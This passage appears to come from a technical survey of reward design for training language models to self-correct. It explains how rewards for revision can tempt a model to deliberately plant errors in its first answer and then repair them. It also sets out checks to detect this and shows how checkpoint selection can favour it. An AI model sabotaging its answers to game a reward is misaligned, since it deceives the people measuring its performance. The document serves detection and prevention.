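The same property would protect the first answer. A reward based on marks counts correcting the planted wrong letter described earlier as full progress, from 0 to 1. But if progress is measured by the model's own chance of ending with a right answer, and the model almost always corrects such a slip, that chance was already close to 1 after the first answer, so the correction earns almost nothing. Saving the real attempt for the revision doesn't help either, because progress measured this way averages zero from any starting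 point. This kind of bonus therefore removes the reward for a wrong start but, as expected from the theorem, adds no incentive to revise.

Setlur and colleagues therefore use a different, fixed prover, which must be neither too weak nor too strong. Suppose the prover makes several attempts and keeps the best, and a step raises the chance that a single attempt succeeds from 10% to 30%. With four attempts, the prover's chance of success rises from 34% to 76%, so the step's benefit is easy to see. With 32 attempts, it rises only from 97% to almost 100%, because a prover that strong succeeds from nearly any starting point. In their tests, when the estimates guided a search for solutions, the best of four attempts worked better than the best of two or of 32.

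Rewarding a step for how often the prover succeeds after it, instead of for how much it changes the prover's success, can fail badly. When Setlur and colleagues did this with strong provers, the model learned to write only rephrasings of the question. The prover could still solve the problem after a rephrasing, so the step scored well even though it contributed nothing.

With rewards for progress, Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters became 11% and 15% more accurate than at their starting points. Both gains were more than 7% larger than with outcome rewards alone. The best prover for both was a 2-billion-parameter model that the models in training soon overtook. A prover can therefore be useful without being a better problem solver, as long as it succeeds more often after good steps than after bad ones.

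These rewards work because the trainer credits each step with its own progress. Over a whole solution, the intermediate terms cancel, so the rewards add up to the final result minus the prover's chance at the start, which the model can't influence. A designer who applied the idea to two answers would also have to credit each answer with its own progress. If the bonus covered only the revision and the first answer shared the credit, the model could gain by writing a first answer that confuses the prover but that the model itself can easily repair. Crediting the first answer with its own progress, which would be negative in this case, removes this incentive.

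### When the model estimates its own progress

Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, apply the idea to long chains of thought. They divide the reasoning into episodes, which end where the model changes direction with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". To measure an episode's progress, they interrupt the model before and after it, make it answer immediately, and see how often the answer is right. The interrupted model has the same weights as the model in training but can't continue reasoning, so its chance of success is different and the bonus doesn't vanish.

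An episode can earn this bonus by making the model more likely to answer correctly, even if it contains no better answer than the previous episode. Qu and colleagues contrast this with SCoRe, which rewards each attempt for being correct and so discourages failed experiments that would have helped later.

Applying the measure to a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 also shows that some reasoning achieves little. When solutions ran to more than 40 episodes, accuracy did not rise steadily from one episode to the next, and sometimes it fell. Stopping the model earlier and taking a majority vote over several immediate answers often did better.

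Because the model both writes the earlier reasoning and makes the estimate, it might seem able to lower its own starting point, either by writing reasoning that leaves it poorly prepared to answer or by learning to answer badly when interrupted.

The published objective guards against poor earlier reasoning by taking that reasoning from a previous checkpoint of the model and rewarding only the episode that follows. In the reinforcement learning version, the trainer generates reasoning up to a random point, then samples several continuations from there, half of which answer at once and half of which keep reasoning. All the continuations share that starting point, so making it worse gives none of them an advantage over the others. Sharing one first program among eight revisions protected the chart-to-code model in the same way. This protection would fail if the update also reinforced the shared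 reasoning, so a designer should exclude those tokens from the update.

Answering badly when interrupted should not increase the model's reward either, because the interrupted answers are in the same comparison group and lose reward when they are wrong. Qu and colleagues do not report a test for either exploit.

The accuracy gains were small. Over five mathematics benchmarks, the average rose from 54.5% to 55.9% for one 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 44.9% to 47.1% for another. Ordinary GRPO reached 55.0% and 46.0%. Earlier training had already taught both models to reason, which left less room for improvement. The reduction in computation was larger, since GRPO needed 1.2 to 1.6 times as many tokens to reach the same accuracy. A plain length penalty also made answers shorter, but it lowered the first model's average to 50.8%.

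Qu and colleagues also trained Llama models to write a solution, look for an error and revise, which is closer to the two-answer setting. The progress bonus again reduced token use, by a factor of about 1.6 compared with GRPO. They measured majority-vote accuracy against the number of tokens, so the results don't show whether the model corrected more wrong answers or spoiled fewer right ones.

### Crediting an attempt with later scores

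Kevin, the kernel-writing model that Baronio and colleagues trained, takes a different approach and pays for no differences at all. Each attempt receives its own score plus a discounted share of every later score:

credit = own score + 0.4 × next score + 0.16 × the one after + …

A correct kernel scores 0.3 plus its speed relative to a standard implementation, and an incorrect one scores 0. The model sees the results of running each kernel before it writes the next, so the task is easier than intrinsic self-correction.

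Baronio and colleagues first considered two simpler schemes. One credited each attempt only with its own score, so a flawed kernel that led to a fast one got nothing. The other credited every attempt with the best score in the series, regardless of what each had contributed. The discounted sum is a compromise, and it also gives partial credit without requiring the designer to decide in advance which partial achievements count as progress. A kernel with one syntax error scores 0, but if the model fixes it on the next attempt, the flawed kernel receives 40% of the credit.

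This scheme gives the model little reason to plant an error. If each right attempt scored 1 and each wrong one 0, a right first attempt would earn at least 1, while a wrong one could earn at most 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 = 0.624 in a series of four, and never more than 0.67 however long the series. Cycling between wrong and right answers doesn't help either, because each spoiled attempt loses its own score. These bounds do not apply to the actual scores, which depend on speed and so have no upper limit. But a better first kernel still earns more than a worse one whenever the later attempts turn out the same.

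A higher discount factor weakens the protection against planted errors. At 0.8, a wrong first attempt in a series of four could earn up to 1.95, nearly twice the minimum for a right one. A model could then gain by planting an error if doing so made the later attempts much better, which is unlikely but no longer impossible.

The scheme also gives no extra reward for improving. With two answers and right-or-wrong marks, it would credit the first answer with r1 + 0.4 × r2 and the revised answer with r2, which does nothing to prevent non-correcting collapse. Kevin probably avoided collapse because its task provided real feedback and a correct kernel can usually still be made faster, so repeating the last attempt was seldom the best choice.

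In training, Kevin wrote four kernels in a row for each task. Baronio and colleagues compared it with a model they had trained on single attempts, using 100 new tasks and giving each model 16 series of eight attempts per task. Both models produced at least one correct kernel for 82% of the tasks. Kevin's fastest kernels averaged 1.10 times the speed of the standard implementation, compared with 0.85 times for the other model's.

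With only one attempt per series, the order reversed, and the model trained on single attempts did slightly better. Similarly, in the comparison of credit schemes, a discounted sum with a factor of 0.4 gave the best results over eight attempts but a weaker first attempt than some of the alternatives. This reward gives the model little reason to start badly, so the weaker start more likely came from splitting training among several attempts. A weaker first answer can therefore be an ordinary side effect of training a model to revise, even when the reward does not encourage sabotage.

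## Checking a trained model for sabotaged first answers

The calculations so far predict what a reward encourages if the training code matches the formula and the model repairs errors about as often as assumed. Neither condition is guaranteed. A designer can reasonably start with the check that takes the least effort, which doesn't need a trained model.

### Scoring made-up answers before training

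A designer can write answers of known quality, run them through the reward code and check that the better ones earn more. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *A-RSI* for a system that trains a vision-language model on program-generated questions. The reward is 1 for a right answer, plus a small bonus for using the required format and minus a small penalty for not ending properly with a final answer. They wrote seven versions of a response to each of 1,000 training questions and scored all 7,000 with the same functions used in training.

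On all 1,000 questions, the right answer scored above the wrong one. The bonus and penalty together are worth less than 1, so they can't make a wrong answer score higher than a right one. The test also confirmed that a wrong answer earns more when it is well formatted or ends properly, so the reward can rise while accuracy stays the same.

Liu and colleagues also tested the verifier on 16 kinds of response to each question, and 220 of its 16,000 verdicts were wrong. All the errors were on 110 multiple-choice questions, where the verifier accepted ambiguous answers if they began with the right option, and also accepted the right option followed by unrelated text. A stricter verifier made no mistakes. Rescoring 16,000 responses from actual training with it changed only one score, so the model had hardly used the loophole. In two-answer training, verifier errors can also look like corrections.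 If the verifier fails to read a right first answer but reads the same answer in the revision, it records a change from wrong to right.

To adapt the test to revision, the designer takes a right and a wrong response to each question, combines them into the four possible pairs, and scores each pair with every term of the reward included. A right-to-right pair should earn at least as much as a wrong-to-right pair. Small terms matter most when the reward is otherwise r2 alone, because these two pairs then tie. A penalty on total length would favor the wrong-to-right pair, since a throwaway first answer followed by one full solution is shorter than two full solutions.

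A reward with a deliberate flip bonus will fail this test, so the designer also has to check how credit is assigned by running a made-up group through the code that computes advantages. In a group with four pairs where both answers are right and four where only the revised answer is right, the right first answers should receive a higher advantage than the wrong ones. This check would catch an implementation of SCoRe's printed objective that omits the discount of 0 given in its appendix.

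Both tests can expose an incentive to plant errors, but neither can predict whether training will act on it.

### Plotting four curves during training

Papers on self-correction often emphasize the gap between first and revised accuracy. Sabotage widens this gap, and so does genuine improvement. In the invented example below, each model answers 100 questions:

| Model | First answers right | Revised answers right | Wrong-to-right flips | Right-to-wrong flips |
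|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 64 | 4 | 0 |
| Learns to repair ten more errors | 60 | 74 | 14 | 0 |
| Plants ten errors and repairs them | 50 | 64 | 14 | 0 |
| Learns to solve ten more questions, then plants ten errors and repairs them | 60 | 74 | 14 | 0 |

All three trained models have a gap of 14 points and the same flip rates. The accuracies reveal the sabotage in the third row, where the first answers got worse while the revised answers stayed the same. A designer should therefore plot both accuracies and both flip rates, using questions outside the training set. These four curves can't distinguish the second row from the fourth, where ordinary learning hides the sabotage, so the designer also needs a comparison with another trained model.

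The training reward is a poor substitute for these curves. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a run that rewarded desirable behavior separately, on top of the reward for a right answer. At step 1,302 the reward was still rising while accuracy fell, and only accuracy on held-out questions revealed the problem. The book recommends rewarding the behavior only when the answer is right. However, a sabotaged pair ends with a right answer, so a flip bonus that depends on the final answer would still reward it.

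### Splitting the gap

The change in the gap between two models splits exactly into two parts:

change in gap = change in revised accuracy − change in first accuracy

SCoRe's result on HumanEval is a good example because its gap grew while its first answers got slightly worse. Kumar and colleagues report percentages, which correspond to these numbers of problems out of 164:

| Model | First program right | Revised program right | Wrong-to-right flips | Right-to-wrong flips |
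|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 88 (53.7%) | 93 (56.7%) | 13 | 8 |
| SCoRe | 86 (52.4%) | 106 (64.6%) | 25 | 5 |

The gap between first and revised programs grew from 5 problems (3.0 points) to 20 (12.2 points). Of the 15 additional problems, 13 came from better revised programs and 2 from worse first programs, so most of the increase is real improvement in the final answer.

A loss of two problems could also easily be due to chance. If exactly one of the two models got the first program right on 20 of the problems, chance would produce a difference with a standard deviation of about 4.5 problems. There is therefore no good reason to suspect sabotage, especially since SCoRe bases the first answer's reward only on that answer's own score.

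The split depends heavily on which model the designer uses for comparison:

| SCoRe compared with | Change in gap | From revised answers | From first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, HumanEval | +9.2 | +7.9 | +1.3 |
| Model fine-tuned on corrections, HumanEval | +14.0 | +10.3 | +3.7 |
| Untrained model, MATH | +15.6 | +23.0 | −7.4 |
| Model trained on single answers, MATH | +6.8 | +5.0 | +1.8 |

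A positive number in the last column means SCoRe's first answers were worse than the other model's. On MATH, comparing SCoRe with single-answer training is a better check for sabotage than comparing it with the untrained model, because almost any training on mathematics would have improved the first answers.

Abbasloo and Cheng use a different split, a standard method for comparing two rates, to separate the effect of better first answers from the effect of better decisions afterwards. Applied to SCoRe's revised accuracy, it gives these contributions in percentage points, calculated from the published flip rates:

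| Test | Total gain | More right first answers | Keeping right answers more often | Repairing wrong answers more often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | +23.0 | +4.5 | +16.6 | +1.9 |
| HumanEval | +7.9 | −0.9 | +1.7 | +7.1 |

On MATH, SCoRe mostly taught the model to stop spoiling its answers. On HumanEval, it mostly taught the model to repair its programs.

The last column can mislead when a model plants errors, because planted errors are easy to repair. The model in the third row of the invented example raised its repair rate from 10% to 28% without improving any final answers. This method would give it 9 points for better repair and take away 9 for worse first answers. To measure repair skill alone, the designer has to give both models the same first answers, as Abbasloo and Cheng do in some of their tests. This excludes planted errors, but a model that repairs supplied errors well may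 not repair its own, as the fine-tuned models in the SCoRe paper showed.

### Comparing first answers with a control

The best control is a model that starts from the same weights and trains on the same questions with the same verifier, but gives only one answer and is rewarded for it. Its accuracy shows roughly how good the first answers could have been. In the invented example, such a control would answer 70 questions correctly, which would reveal that the model in the fourth row sabotages its first answers.

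The designer should compare the two models after the same number of training steps. Abbasloo and Cheng train each model until its curve flattens and then compare models at a common step, because comparing each model at its own peak would mix the effects of the reward and training time. They mostly follow this rule, but they take the results for their Qwen control from step 275 and those for most of the other Qwen models from step 250.

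Averages can hide a loss on a single benchmark, so it helps to compare benchmarks individually. On Qwen3-8B, first answers after Self-Disagreement were better than the control's on eight of nine benchmarks and half a point worse on the ninth. On Gemma-2 9B, the two averages were nearly equal, but on SAT mathematics questions the control scored 85.2% and Self-Disagreement 82.5%. That difference is larger than would be expected from variation between training runs. Still, one such result among 18 comparisons is not surprising, and Self-Disagreement's reward gives the model little reason to plant errors. The SAT mathematics questions would be a sensible place to start reading individual answers.

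Another useful control keeps the whole exchange but rewards only the first answer. Abbasloo and Cheng trained a Qwen model this way, and after 150 steps it got 69.1% of first answers right. The model trained with the full reward got 71.0%, a difference of six questions in 327. Each figure comes from one run, but there is no sign that rewarding the later answer made the first one worse.

If first answers fall short of the control's, as SCoRe's did on Gemma, sabotage is only one possible reason. The designer should decide in advance how large a shortfall is acceptable and whether the test can detect it. If two models disagree on a tenth of the questions, the difference between their scores varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points on 500 questions and 0.45 points on 5,000. A 500-question test can therefore detect a large drop but will often miss a loss of one or two points.

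### Looking for errors on easy questions

A model that gives a wrong first answer to a hard question may have made a genuine mistake. Wrong first answers are more suspicious on questions that the model nearly always solved before training, particularly if its revisions correct almost all of them.

The designer can find such questions by sampling the starting model many times. Abbasloo and Cheng took 32 samples per question when choosing their training data. The easiest of the questions they excluded would be the most useful for detecting sabotage.

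Suppose the starting model gets 2% of answers wrong on a set of 200 easy questions, or about four errors per pass. If the trained model gets 20 first answers wrong and corrects 19 of them when it revises, chance is a very unlikely explanation. General damage from training is also unlikely, because it should harm the revised answers too.

The designer needs fresh samples from the starting model to estimate its error rate on these questions. A model that gets a question wrong 5% of the time still has a 19% chance of answering it correctly in all 32 samples, so the samples used to select the questions understate its error rate. This check also misses errors planted on questions that the model learned to solve during training. For those, the designer can use the single-answer control to identify the easy questions instead.

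### Reading the answers and measuring the edits

Checking for sabotage requires looking at the responses themselves, because accuracy figures don't show why a first answer was wrong. The clearest evidence is a response whose reasoning reaches the right result but whose stated answer is different. In a case from Ding and colleagues, the model worked out one option and then chose another. A program can find possible cases by searching for the stored correct answer in the reasoning before a wrong stated answer. Someone still has to read them, since a model may mention the right option only to reject it.

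Language models can help read large numbers of cases. To check whether a model had reasoned its way to a new answer after a challenge, Abbasloo and Cheng used three language models from different companies as judges. They hid the stored answer and the name of the model being judged. The judges agreed fairly well on the quality of the reasoning (0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A similar panel could judge whether a first answer follows from the reasoning above it. The panel should also judge responses from the starting model, because models sometimes write down the wrong letter without any sabotage.

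This method can assess only the visible reasoning, a limit that Abbasloo and Cheng acknowledge for their own judges. A model that deliberately makes an early error and then reasons consistently from it would look like one that made an honest mistake.

The designer should also set aside first answers that hit the length limit. The verifier counts an unfinished answer as wrong, so finishing it in the revision looks like a correction. Liu and colleagues compared two training methods whose average scores differed by 2.05 points. Questions that both models finished contributed −0.60 points to the difference, while questions that at least one model failed to finish contributed +2.66, so the higher score came entirely from the second group.

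The size of the edits is another clue. To detect models that hardly changed their answers, Kumar and colleagues divided the edit distance between the two answers (the number of changes needed to turn one into the other) by the answers' combined length. A designer looking for sabotage would check whether unusually many wrong-to-right flips involve tiny changes.

A very small edit can be an honest correction. In one SCoRe example, the model has to write a program that counts the even and odd digits of a number. Its first program fails on negative numbers because it treats the minus sign as a digit. The revised program fixes this by adding a call to the absolute-value function, a change of five characters. A large edit can also follow a sabotaged first answer, since a model can plant a wrong letter and then rewrite the whole solution in different words. Edit sizes are therefore most useful for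 choosing which cases to read and for comparing the trained model with its starting point.

### The checks on Self-Disagreement

Having seen the exploit in their own code, Abbasloo and Cheng made its absence "a check that must pass" for their method, though they don't describe the run in which it appeared. An appendix reports three results:

- At matched steps, first-answer accuracy did not fall in the models trained with an opposing argument.
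- The final answer repeated the challenger's answer 39% to 42% of the time in models rewarded for their verdicts, compared with 69% in a model that went through the same exchange but earned a reward only for its first answer.
- Format failures were rare, except in SCoRe's first answers on Gemma.

The models that defended their answers best copied less from the challenge. More copying would have been a warning sign, because a model could plant an error in its first answer and then copy the right answer from the challenge.

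The researchers call the first result a control, not an achievement. First answers improved in every model they trained, including the one that received no reward for its final answer, so the improvement isn't evidence for their method. It also can't rule out hidden sabotage on its own, since a model can plant errors while its first-answer accuracy rises. The comparison with the single-answer control is stronger evidence.

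They also point out that the checks detect only one kind of failure. A model that refuses every valid correction would pass all three, so they penalize stubbornness in the reward and measure it separately. None of the three checks covers easy questions or answers that contradict their own reasoning, so the checks could have missed a small amount of sabotage.

### Choosing a checkpoint

Sabotage can also enter when the trainer chooses among checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during a run. Per-answer credit keeps the update from reinforcing planted errors, but it doesn't affect this choice. If the trainer picks the checkpoint with the highest total reward, and that reward has a negative weight on r1, the choice favors worse first answers.

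Two invented checkpoints show the effect under SCoRe's summed reward:

| Checkpoint | First answers right | Revised answers right | Average of 11 × r2 − 9 × r1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 64% | 1.64 |
| B | 50% | 60% | 2.10 |

Checkpoint B is less accurate on both answers but has the higher reward. Under this formula, a 10-point drop in first-answer accuracy raises the reward by more than a drop of up to 8 points in revised accuracy lowers it.

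Kumar and colleagues chose the checkpoints with the highest training reward, although they note that a small held-out set would also work. It is unclear whether that reward included the progress bonus. Their published first-answer accuracies show no sign of harm, but a designer who uses the same procedure with a different model may end up with worse first answers.

An experiment with much simpler learners shows that selection can bring out behavior that the update alone does not. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a game in which an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward now and raises it in the next round. The researchers set the discount to 0, so the agent should care only about the present and always defect.

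Simple learning algorithms behaved as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many agents at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With the same rewards, agents could now learn to cooperate with their future selves, because those that happened to cooperate earned more over time and so were copied. Krueger and colleagues describe the incentive as hidden from the original learner and revealed by the outer loop of selection.

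Planting an error has the same structure, since it gives up reward on the first answer to gain more on the second. SCoRe's discount of 0 keeps the update from rewarding this trade, but selection on total reward can still favor it. The effect should be much weaker when a trainer selects a checkpoint only once, because that choice is limited to existing differences. It is more concerning when a trainer selects repeatedly, for instance by starting each stage from the highest-scoring checkpoint of the last. Choosing α or other settings by the size of the gap between the first and second answers creates a similar pressure.

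Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating agents among copies of the environment, so that no agent would benefit from its own earlier sacrifices. This worked in their simple games but not in a simulated recommendation system. For revision, an easier remedy is to select checkpoints on plain accuracy. Revised accuracy alone is not quite enough, because it gives a planted error that the model repairs the same credit as an answer that was right from the start. A designer can choose the checkpoint with the best revised accuracy among those whose first answers are close enough in accuracy to the control's.

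### Seeding mistakes across training rounds

This concern may also apply to training that runs in several rounds, where the model's conversations from one round become prompts for the next, though this hypothesis is untested. Suppose that some of the model's responses tend both to contain small mistakes and to correct any mistake made earlier in the conversation. If the judge scores a correction higher than an answer that was right all along, these responses may get enough reward to persist after the first round. Their mistakes then appear in the prompts for the second round, where responses of the same kind have more to correct and get more reward. Over many rounds, training could come to favor a model that makes mistakes for later responses to correct, even though no single update rewards a mistake for making a later correction possible.

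The hypothesis requires both a judge who likes corrections and a link between the habit of making mistakes and a stronger habit of correcting them. If careful responses corrected the extra mistakes equally well, they would benefit just as much, and seeding would give no advantage. The experiments by Krueger and colleagues make the general mechanism plausible, but they didn't involve language models or corrections.

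To test the hypothesis, a trainer could run the same rounds twice, once with prompts from the current model and once with prompts from a frozen one. After each round, the models from both runs would answer a fixed set of questions with no earlier conversation. If the hypothesis is right, mistakes should become more common in the first run than in the second.
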